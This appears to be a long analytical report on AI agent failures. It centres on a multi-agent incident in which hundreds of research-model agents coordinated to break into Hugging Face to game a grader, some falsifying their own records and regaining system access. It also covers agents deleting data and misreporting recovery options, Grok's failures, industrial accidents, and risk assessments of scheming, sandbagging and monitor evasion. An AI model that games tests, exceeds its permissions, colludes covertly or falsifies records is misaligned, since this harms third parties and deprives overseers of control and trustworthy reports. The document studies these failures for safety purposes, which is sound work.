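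The agents also developed rules for claiming a piece of work, asking others to hold off, and vetoing a plan. In one team, a file that everybody depended on disappeared, and the agent responsible for it did not respond. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only one agent could make changes. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, heard no objection, and put the copy in place. The absent agent later returned and thanked the teammate.

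Other agents ignored these rules. One announced a risky plan, gave the rest about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Another complained that a group of agents was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. Agents duplicated work, impersonated one another by accident and confidently predicted events that never happened. After one case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages so others could check who had sent them, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

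The agents had impressive absolute coherence but little relative coherence, since hundreds of them worked for days on a false assumption and achieved far less together than they could have. They needed little relative coherence to get into Hugging Face, because one success was enough and any agent could share it with the rest.

The agents were just as inconsistent about ethics. Wijk and colleagues often found agents acknowledging in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One wrote that the attack was beyond its intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents refused, including one quoted by OpenAI that called the others' actions "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But the investigators found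 only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

One agent proposed sending the owner of a private dataset a polite email asking for access, and invited objections. Another vetoed the idea because it considered this manipulation of a real person. Judging by its handle, the objector had made the early breakthroughs in the attack on Hugging Face. Its willingness to break into a company but not to deceive a stranger by email is hard to reconcile with a single settled goal. It fits better with the mixture of habits that Greenblatt described in April.

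Activity fell steeply after 12 July. All eleven agents that an analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that day, but this does not show that the group collapsed because it lost them. A large share of the ordinary members stopped at the same moment, and some had less reason to continue because the attack had produced nothing useful about the grader. The collapse was also incomplete. On 13 July a new coordinator emerged and agents turned their attention back to OpenAI's own systems. Later agents rediscovered the messages and adopted the group's conventions. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain access to OpenAI's systems. They may have inherited only the tools and not the aims, but stopping the instances that began an attack is clearly not always enough to end it.

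### Variation between runs, or a bias the copies share?

In Hägele and colleagues' terms, the incident would count mostly as variance if each agent had decided independently and unpredictably whether to attack, and mostly as bias if copies of one model had all tended to make the same choice. Either description fits the numbers, depending on which agents we include.

If attacking Hugging Face counts as the wrong answer and not attacking as the right one, error-incoherence is 1 minus the share of agents that attacked. OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched, so the first row of the table assumes 20,000.

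| Agents counted | Share that attacked | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | 3.5% | 0.965 |
| The 1,200 that exchanged messages | 58% | 0.42 |
| The 533 already active for some hours when the attack took off | over 90% | under 0.1 |

The failure would look rare and apparently random to an evaluator looking at all the agents, but almost completely consistent to one looking only at those in contact with the others. This is a rough use of the measure, which the researchers designed for repeated runs of a single task, where the runs cannot influence one another.

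The agents in the last row were also a selected group. Will Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation) that agents were unlikely to discover the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that found them may have been unusually easy to persuade because other agents gave them a justification for what they were already doing. The 90% therefore applies to agents that had gotten stuck and started to cheat, and a typical agent with a solvable task might have refused.

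Several facts still suggest that the copies shared a disposition. Agents of the research model had been improvising ways to communicate during training since May. When OpenAI cleared the messages in early July, without yet understanding what they meant, new agents set up another exchange within about two days. They did so more than once. The first exchange began about five hours before the one that became popular, and the agent that founded the popular one did not know about it. No message could have passed on the idea, so it probably came from the weights or from a situation the agents shared.

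OpenAI reviewed the reasoning that models wrote during one of the training runs that produced the research model. It found that severe cases of unauthorized communication became more common as training went on, as did attempts to get around the environment's limits, which sometimes earned a high score. The agents may also have worked together more easily because they were copies. Many of their messages were so terse that an outsider could hardly follow them, yet other agents seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that instances of the same or similar models already share much of the context when they work on similar tasks.

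More than one model showed this disposition. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and Anderson reports that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs in tests by UK AISI. Using models from different companies might therefore protect less against this kind of failure than against a faulty update.

The earlier arithmetic on correlated lapses used a trigger that affects half of all agents. In this incident, the trigger was a combination of a hopeless task, plenty of time and the discovery of others in the same position, and over 90% of the agents that faced all three conditions joined in. But the agents had influenced one another, so this was one event rather than hundreds of independent decisions. The attack might not have spread if more agents had objected early on, since early warnings sharply reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments. We cannot estimate how likely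 that was from a single case. New agents would very probably have found one another again, but it is much less certain that they would have attacked Hugging Face.

### Competing readings

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the simplest explanation in July, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. Alexander argues that when companies train agents on tasks such as coding and hacking, the agents learn goals based on success. These goals are to succeed at the current task, to repeat actions that led to success before, and to become more capable in general. On this view, the incident is a textbook example of the classical worry that a machine will pursue its assigned task by means its makers would never have approved.

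Much of what emerged in August supports this. The agents pursued a high score by any available route, and many went on to gather capabilities they had no immediate use for. But Alexander was writing before anyone outside the investigation knew about the false belief or the volunteers. An agent that wanted only to succeed at its own task had no reason to sacrifice that task to help strangers. Alexander's second kind of goal can explain the volunteers' behaviour, because training had rewarded cooperation. However, that explanation fits almost any behaviour that training happened to reward, so it predicts much less about what such agents will do next.

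Outside experts disagreed about whether "rogue" was the right word. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said the system did what it was asked to do, but cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, thought the word fitted because the behaviour was so far from what OpenAI intended, even if the model had no malicious goals. They mostly agree about what happened, but Hobbhahn's point matters more for risk because a break-in does the same harm whether or not the agent is malicious.

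Anderson attributes the attack to interaction among the agents. A group can have properties that none of its members has, so tests of single agents may miss them. Aims confined to one context can still be dangerous if one instance changes course and leads others to follow. He recommends that companies prepare for many agents turning suddenly at once. He argues that such turns would undermine safety arguments that rest on today's models having no consistent goal across contexts, but he considers these failures less risky than coordinated scheming.

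Anderson also expects groups of misbehaving agents to become more ambitious over time, since an agent with a modest aim rarely needs help. The incident partly supports this. The group began by seeking answers and later sought access as well, and in the busiest hour 66 of the 100 newcomers showed an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. But everything the group did was still meant to help with the test. An essay on an AI safety forum went further than Anderson and blamed a fixation on single powerful systems, both at OpenAI and among its critics. It argued that researchers had described the dangers of groups of agents years before, yet most commentary still discussed the incident as a step towards a takeover by one model.

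These two accounts can be combined. Few agents would have looked for help without a strong individual drive towards apparent success, and if the agents had not been in contact, most would have failed alone and the damage would have been far smaller. The group was also more than the sum of these drives, because it persuaded some agents to give up the success they had been seeking.

The most pessimistic reading came from Cotra, one of the investigators, who published a personal account soon after the joint report, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. She had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately to steal an answer key, but found over a thousand in contact with one another. She judged the incident to be more than halfway from the reward hacking of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In her scenario, the takeover would begin inside an AI company, where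 agents would first set up a hidden operation. They would then weaken the systems meant to detect them and draw in newer models, while the company handed over more and more of its work.

Some of these steps did occur on a small scale. Agents gained control of some of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and a later model used what they had left behind. But a takeover would differ in more than scale. The agents were trying to get a test result, which they could have had on the first evening, while much of a takeover plan consists of hiding from people for months. Cotra acknowledges that the agents made little effort to hide from people. They did work hard to deceive the automated grader, and she argues that they could easily have directed the same skills at human investigators. This is a reasonable warning about capability, but the incident doesn't show how likely such a change of target is.

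The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, rejects the language of plots and civilizations. He thinks an agent that runs for thousands of steps without supervision will probably end up with a garbled version of its original goal. He also warns against treating the agents' written reasoning as a confession, because models sometimes give reasons unrelated to how they reached an answer, and they were trained on a great deal of science fiction about rebellious machines.

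Newport at first thought the swarm was a few agents that had divided up their own work, as is common in coding tools. On 1 September he corrected this to many hundreds of independent agents. His point about reasoning still holds, and it weakens the evidence about motives, which comes largely from what agents wrote to themselves. It weakens the evidence about organization less, because agents answered questions, waited when others asked them to, and used what others had sent, whatever caused them to write what they wrote.

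A garbled goal fits some of the evidence, such as agents forgetting their own tasks, but it doesn't fit their persistent search for a way past the grader as well. A reader replying to Newport observed that describing the agents as having beliefs and goals allows predictions. For example, the agents would probably have skipped most of what they did if they had not "believed" that the grader would check their methods. This description can be convenient whether or not the agents believed anything.

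### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The last question matters most for assessing the danger from short-lived goals.

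OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication and limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They judged that the remaining redactions were not important to their conclusions, except where they said otherwise.

The transcripts available during their second visit, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final collection of about 1,300 transcripts contained over 90%. They discovered only after receiving this collection that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. They found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small and obvious tests, but they might have missed more skilful falsification.

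Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on AI to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly deceptive. The investigators warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, and they could not rule out that it had lied.

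These problems affect some findings more than others. To check the data, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had the AI search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a probable author for six more, so the scale of the exchange is well established. Claims about why agents joined and how well they worked together depend more on the AI's summaries and deserve less confidence.

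### Under production settings

The research model ran without most of the protections that OpenAI applies to its products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's products. This suggests that the misbehaviour depends strongly on context rather than on a goal the model holds everywhere. The drop cannot rule out a hidden goal, because a model with one might behave better where it expects closer supervision. But agents hiding a goal would probably have tried harder to avoid human attention than these did.

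OpenAI also found that its monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight, so they might still miss the next incident.

A 100-fold reduction could still leave many cases. Suppose that one agent in 30 attacks outside systems under test conditions, and one in 3,000 in production. A company that gave 300,000 agents similar tasks would then have about 100 attackers. But these attackers might make contact with each other much less often. If 12 agents had taken part in July instead of 1,200, many requests for help would probably have gone unanswered, and few agents could have built on each other's discoveries. Low numbers would offer less protection if agents in production routinely shared files and long-term memory, because attackers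 could then find one another without breaking any rule.

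## Observed lapses in deployed systems and the record of technical accidents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together for days, but in everyday use agents have mostly done harm by deleting something, giving bad advice or repeating what they should have ignored. Journalists and the companies involved have described several of these cases in enough detail to show what happened, whether any goal explains it and how people repaired the damage.

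### Three deletions

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a service that lets people build software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant nobody could change the live system. According to Fortune (2025), the agent changed it anyway and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

When Lemkin asked why, the agent replied that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. Models' accounts of their own reasons are often unreliable, so this reply is weak evidence about the cause. The deletion served no obvious goal, since it destroyed the project the agent was working on.

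The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. He was able to recover the data manually, and The Stack noted that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Some later accounts say that the agent lied to cover its tracks, but Lemkin allowed that it might not have known about the recovery options. Either way, if he had believed it and given up, the loss would have been permanent. Replit's chief executive said the company was now automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and building a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separating the databases limits what an agent can destroy, whatever its reason for acting.

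In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", because someone had set up the access controls wrongly. It said that the failure affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. The Financial Times also reported an earlier incident with another Amazon coding tool. Amazon denied that this incident had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

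Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's report are compatible. The engineer's account had wider permissions than Amazon intended, and the change didn't require the usual approval from a second person. But Kiro still chose the drastic option of deleting and rebuilding, which is a common fix for a broken test environment and a bad one for a service customers are using. Kiro was doing the job engineers had given it, so we don't need to assume a hidden goal to explain the outage.

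In the third case, an agent lost a clear instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to summarize its earlier context (compaction), and the summary left out her instruction. The agent then deleted hundreds of emails.

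Lost instructions had caused the same kind of violation in the *Governance Decay* experiments. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she had repeatedly told it to stop. Although the agent's behavior slightly resembles the resistance to shutdown described in the classical argument, nothing in Yue's account suggests that it tried to protect itself, and killing its processes stopped it. It later wrote that it had saved her rule in its memory and that the mistake would not happen again, but that assurance holds only if later instances read the rule and obey it.

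An agent can also do harm without permission to change anything, because people act on its advice. In March 2026 a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted a wrong answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval, and another employee followed it. Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, reports that for almost two hours engineers had access to sensitive data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data. The same month, Amazon said that one recent outage of its shopping site involved an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It blamed its own systems for letting one person's error spread too far.

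### One update, every conversation

Each of these agents caused damage in one place, but Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, went wrong in many conversations at once.

Late on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the code around Grok and accidentally restored old instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the instructions encouraged Grok to be unafraid of offending the "politically correct", to reply like a human and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The next day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without prompting. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

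xAI traced the behaviour to particular lines by testing Grok with and without parts of its instructions. The line about tone had led it to go along with extremist posts in the same thread when it should have refused. The company removed the old code, rebuilt the system and published the new instructions. It could do so quickly because the fault was in the text and software around the model and not in a goal that training had put there.

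This is close to a pure case of correlated lapses, since one change affected instances that had nothing else in common. Similar lapses had happened before. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that in May Grok had denied the Holocaust and brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and that xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users baited it into similar statements within a day.

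The episode also continued to affect Grok after the repair. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), a newer Grok had no surname, so when a user asked for one it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" posts. xAI then instructed Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of earlier versions. Text from one set of instances had reached others through the public web, although no instance was trying to pass it on. xAI could correct its own instructions within a day or two, but it could not remove the posts, jokes and news stories that later instances would read.

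### Three accidents without AI agents

Ordinary software has caused far larger failures than any of these agents has. Three of those failures show what can happen when one fault reaches many machines or traders at once.

| Accident | How long the fault was active | Scale | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | About half an hour | The Dow Jones share index fell about 9% at its lowest | Prices regained most of the loss that afternoon, and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades |
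| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | 45 minutes | Unwanted trades in 154 stocks cost the firm more than $460 million | Investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a rival within a year |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | 78 minutes | About 8.5 million computers crashed, at an estimated cost of $5.4 billion to the largest US companies | About 97% of the machines were back after six days |

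A technician at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, was installing code for a new kind of order and missed one of the firm's eight trading servers. That server still held a program Knight had not used since 2003, and the new orders happened to switch it on. The program no longer had the check that stopped it once an order was filled, so it kept buying and selling.

Knight's staff suspected the new code and made things worse by removing it from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which set off the old program on those as well. An automatic system had sent 97 emails mentioning the fault before trading opened, but the staff who received them did not treat them as alarms. Like Yue's agent, the trading program kept carrying out its routine competently after losing the rule that limited it.

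No single faulty program caused the flash crash. According to US regulators, an investment firm was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of the share index. Its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. An automatic five-second pause on the exchange halted the fall in the futures. Meanwhile, many firms had stopped trading individual shares, some of which sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Economists still disagree about how much the large sale contributed to the crash, and prosecutors later charged a British trader over fake orders placed the same day.

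CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of the Windows operating system. In July 2024 it sent customers a small data file that referred to a 21st value where the software supplied only 20. When the software looked for the missing value, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the affected computers crashed again each time they started, before they could receive the correction. Technicians had to restart them in a special mode and delete the file, often one computer at a time, so repairs took days. Delta Air Lines took much longer to recover than its competitors, cancelling about 7,000 flights over five days, because it struggled to restore the system that assigns crews to planes.

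### Complex and tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation for such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which classifies technologies by two properties. A system is complex if its parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in, because there are no spare stocks, substitutes or pauses. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since the library stays open when a lecturer falls ill, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

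Perrow's main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the control room light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the reactor held too much water when it held too little, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was manageable, and the operators' decisions made some sense given what they could see.

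Perrow argued that if a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will eventually combine to get past the safeguards, however careful the staff are. He called such accidents "normal" because the structure of the system produces them, not because they are frequent. Adding safety devices may not solve the problem, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

Others objected that some complex, tightly coupled systems run for decades with very few serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied American air traffic control, aircraft carriers and a nuclear power company, and called them high-reliability organizations. Staff at these organizations train constantly, check each other's work and report their own mistakes. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

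The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons, which had never produced an accidental nuclear explosion. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he described many near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear on a fence for a saboteur and raised the alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin signaled nuclear-armed fighters to launch. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights. A record without accidental nuclear explosions may therefore reflect good practice, luck or both.

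Even if La Porte and Roberts are right, their findings offer limited reassurance about AI agents. Aircraft carrier routines developed over decades around equipment that changes slowly. AI companies release new models every few months, and the public sometimes learns about accidents only through leaks and rebuttals, as it did with Kiro. Agents also add complexity, because nobody can list in advance what they will do, and they tighten coupling, because they act faster than people can read. They might also loosen coupling, for example by detecting a failing part early, but that helps only if the monitoring agents don't fail for the same reason as the part.

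### The outages of November 2026

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures of large systems between 11 and 17 November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. Many people suspected a common cause, but the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that an attack had caused them. A cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system, which became public a week later, was a separate incident.

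Microsoft's outage resembles the accidents in Perrow's book. The Associated Press dates it to 11 November, but according to Microsoft's final report, summarized in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), it began on the 12th and lasted almost 24 hours. In July, Microsoft had updated the servers that route traffic to its email service. The update contained a defect that appeared only under heavy load and was worst on powerful machines. The load tests had focused on weaker ones (Constantin, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, 2026). The update ran worldwide without trouble for more than three months.

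The defect then coincided with three conditions that Microsoft (2026) describes as normally harmless in combination. Maintenance had reduced the number of servers available, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the email servers, and North American usage was at its peak. When one server stopped responding, the system automatically sent its traffic to others. This transfer normally protects the service, but here it spread the fault, and the other servers failed in the same way. Within two hours more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Servers that restarted failed again under the waiting traffic. Microsoft's usual ways of reversing a change did not work quickly on a change this old, so engineers had to write a new update.

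On 13 November a network fault led the FAA to stop flights across the country from taking off for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* that the agency's early investigation points to two sites, including a radio site in Arkansas where a contractor had been installing a new router. JPMorgan Chase blamed its own trouble on a software bug, and Apple blamed a faulty internal update.

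AI played an indirect part in at least one of the failures. AI tools had recently found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and the authorities had urged everyone to install patches. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some NSA systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching. The NSA referred to scheduled maintenance. Microsoft said neither AI nor agents had caused its outage, which came from a defect dating from July.

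Operators hurry to install patches because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and Google reported the same month that attackers now use AI to work backwards from patches to the flaws they fix. Operators who test a patch for two weeks may be open to attack during that time, while those who install it at once risk an outage. Senator Mark Warner blamed the rush to patch for the November failures. If he is right, AI can lead many organizations to change their systems in the same few days, so unrelated operators could fail at the same time even if no AI system makes a mistake.

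But Mark Giles, research director at the company behind the outage tracker Downdetector, told Gioino that the cluster looked like coincidence. Downdetector counts an outage as large if users in the United States file more than 50,000 reports about one company in a day, and it sees slightly more than one a week. That week had four. If large outages were independent and averaged 1.1 a week, a week with at least four would come about once a year, so chance alone could explain November. Weeks with five or more would come only once in three or four years, yet the past year had two. One was Christmas week, which suggests that some outages do share causes, though perhaps just heavy use. Giles also said that, leaving out the pandemic years, outages in American and British data have fallen since about 2022, while companies were adopting AI very quickly.

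### What a record of recoveries shows

People fixed all of these failures, or at least survived them. Lemkin got the data back, xAI corrected Grok, flights resumed, and share prices returned to sensible levels within the hour. Even Knight's collapse harmed few people besides its owners and staff. This is evidence that modern economies can absorb many kinds of technical failure, including some that hit millions of machines.

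The record so far is much weaker evidence about future agents. Companies have used agents with real permissions for only a few years, and three years without a catastrophe would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 63%. Few people think the chance is anywhere near that high, because agents' access is still limited, but that access is growing. Amazon, for example, wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, and its employees said the tools received the same permissions as the person using them.

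Success also makes people bolder. Yue gave the agent access to her real inbox because it had handled a small one for weeks, and she later said she "got overconfident". An organization that does the same will widen an agent's access after each month without trouble, until the agent encounters a situation that the small trial did not include.

Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the cause of the malfunction. If people take half an hour to understand and stop a malfunction, the damage depends mostly on how much the system can do in that time, and agents keep getting faster and more numerous.

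The record doesn't justify alarm on its own either. Reporters write about the agent that deletes a database and not the thousands that behave properly, so we can't infer much from a few striking cases about how often agents fail. A growing number of small accidents need not lead to a large one, and may even help prevent one, because people learn from them. After the flash crash, regulators extended automatic trading pauses to individual shares, and after December's outage, Amazon began requiring a colleague to review changes to live systems. This learning works best for common failures, and the next rare one may be unlike anything people have fixed before.

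### From accident to catastrophe

Hägele and colleagues expect some AI failures to resemble industrial accidents, which can be catastrophic. In December 1984 a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked about 40 tonnes of poisonous gas and killed several thousand people. A cooling system that could have slowed the reaction was off, a flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service, and the remaining equipment could not contain the gas. Perrow later wrote that a catastrophe requires the right circumstances just as an accident requires the right errors. At Bhopal the plant stood next to a densely populated district, and the gas leaked at night, when people were asleep.

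*Irreversible actions.* Nobody could recover the gas once it had escaped. Replit's customer could restore the data, but the outcome would have been worse if the agent's account had also controlled the backups. Most agent actions today are digital, and people can often reverse them if they have kept backups that the agents can't access. Physical damage takes longer to repair. The largest electrical transformers, for instance, can take two years or more to replace.

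*No human fallback.* The FAA could halt departures because aircraft that have not taken off are safe on the ground. In July 2024 hospitals went back to paper records. A water supply or a ventilator cannot be stopped safely, so someone must stay in practice at running it by hand. Repair can also depend on the failed system. When Facebook disappeared from the internet for about six hours in October 2021, its engineers lost many of the internal tools they would normally have used to fix it. A company whose staff diagnose every fault with the help of AI agents would face the same problem if those agents went down.

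*One shared supplier.* By Microsoft's estimate, the CrowdStrike file crashed fewer than 1% of Windows computers. The disruption was wide because the software's customers included many airlines, banks and hospitals. Suppliers, including those of AI agents, can reduce this danger by releasing each update to a small group first, as CrowdStrike promised to do after the crashes. A staged release catches a file that crashes computers at once, but not a defect like Microsoft's, which caused no failure for more than three months, until the right conditions arose.

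A catastrophe through lapses would probably need all three of these conditions. Irreversible damage in one place would be a local disaster, and a shared failure that people can undo would cause only a brief disruption. Suppose that one company's agents ran the control rooms of most of a continent's power grid, that the utilities had let their experienced operators go, and that a misread alarm led the agents to overload large transformers in many places on the same day. Millions of people could be without electricity, and soon without running water, for months. Protective devices that disconnect overloaded equipment independently of the control room should prevent most of the damage, provided they aren't connected to the agents too.

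## Risk assessments that count unreliability as a safeguard

An agent that forgets a rule and deletes someone's email would probably also be bad at carrying out a secret plan. When AI companies judge whether a new model is safe to use, their risk assessments count this unreliability among the things that would stop it from doing serious harm on purpose.

The clearest example is Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic used heavily itself and made available to a small number of outside customers. The update assesses whether the model might, without being told to, sabotage safety research, plant weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of later models or copy itself to outside computers. It rates the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

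### How Anthropic reasoned about Mythos Preview

Anthropic distinguishes two forms of misalignment. In "coherent" misalignment, one consistent agent with bad aims drives most of the model's behavior, even when it hides those aims. This is close to a stable optimizer. In "context-dependent" misalignment, the model has harmful aims only in particular situations, perhaps very rare ones, and is safe otherwise. An instance in such a situation would go through what this report calls a bout of goal pursuit.

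Anthropic considers the coherent form more severe, because such a model would act on its best opportunities and its instances could work together across contexts. The context-dependent form is harder to find, since an audit has to happen on the right situation. The case against the coherent form runs as follows:

1. A model with a harmful aim everywhere would have to hide it through an audit and a period of monitored use by Anthropic's staff.
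2. Mythos Preview is bad at keeping secrets.
3. Neither the audit nor the monitoring revealed such an aim.
4. The model therefore probably doesn't have one.

The case against the context-dependent form needs more steps:

1. Something unusual in its context might give an instance a harmful aim.
2. To do major harm, the instance would usually have to pass on its aim or plan to other instances.
3. It would have to do so in text, such as code or internal messages, which automatic monitors and employees read. If the text reached hundreds of instances over a few days, somebody would probably notice.
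4. Instances might instead communicate outside the company, for example on the open internet, and work out there how to get round its monitoring.
5. Planning of that kind, however, seems "beyond the level of carefulness and strategic competence usually displayed by Mythos Preview".

The last step, an argument from weakness, is the one Mallen expects to fail soon as models get better at planning and hacking.

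Anthropic had some measurements to support counting unreliability as a safeguard. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, compared with about 0% for earlier models. When the researchers told it to attempt only tasks it was confident of hiding, it chose a single task and succeeded on about 35% of its attempts. The same instructions made it less successful on a second test, so the 35% result may have been luck.

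Another test concerned sabotage too rare for an audit to catch. The researchers asked models to perform a harmless action at a specific low rate. Without an obvious source of randomness or a hint about how to use one, none of the models could match the rate, and they almost never performed the action.

These tests do not show that the model lacks the skills for sabotage. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview may be able to perform every task its scenarios require if it has enough computing power, nobody is watching and it can keep trying. The safeguard is only that the model probably couldn't do these things unseen and at the first attempt.

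### The help of a bad reputation

Unreliability also protects Anthropic because it leads people to check the model's work. Anthropic lists "limited trust in overall reliability" as a safeguard of moderate strength in its sandbagging scenario, in which a model deliberately does poor work, such as writing buggy code for safety experiments. Claude makes enough honest mistakes that staff review its code and validate important results, and these checks would also catch many deliberate errors. On projects that matter to at least one employee, Anthropic thinks sandbagging would be unlikely to produce fundamentally wrong conclusions, or to more than quadruple the time needed to get an experiment right. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable.

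Unreliability also has a drawback that the rating doesn't fully reflect, because frequent honest mistakes make deliberate ones harder to notice. An engineer who corrects twenty careless bugs a week has little reason to suspect that another was intentional. Anthropic acknowledges that low-level sandbagging may look like innocent error, but argues that anything frequent enough to matter would attract attention.

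It also quotes an analogy from its own description of the model. A seasoned mountain guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs. Similarly, people give a more dependable model more access and watch it less.

Anthropic excludes "honest mistakes" from this assessment. It counts reckless shortcuts, such as a model bypassing a security rule to finish a task and leaving a permanent hole behind, but not an agent misreading an alarm. The "very low" rating therefore does not cover correlated lapses of that kind. The assessment treats unreliability mostly as a safeguard, though this trait would be a hazard in a control room.

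### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August and covered newer models, including Mythos 5. Its argument about misalignment begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes or might change suddenly as models get larger. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the document, the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low".

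METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers tended to agree that the risk from the July models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

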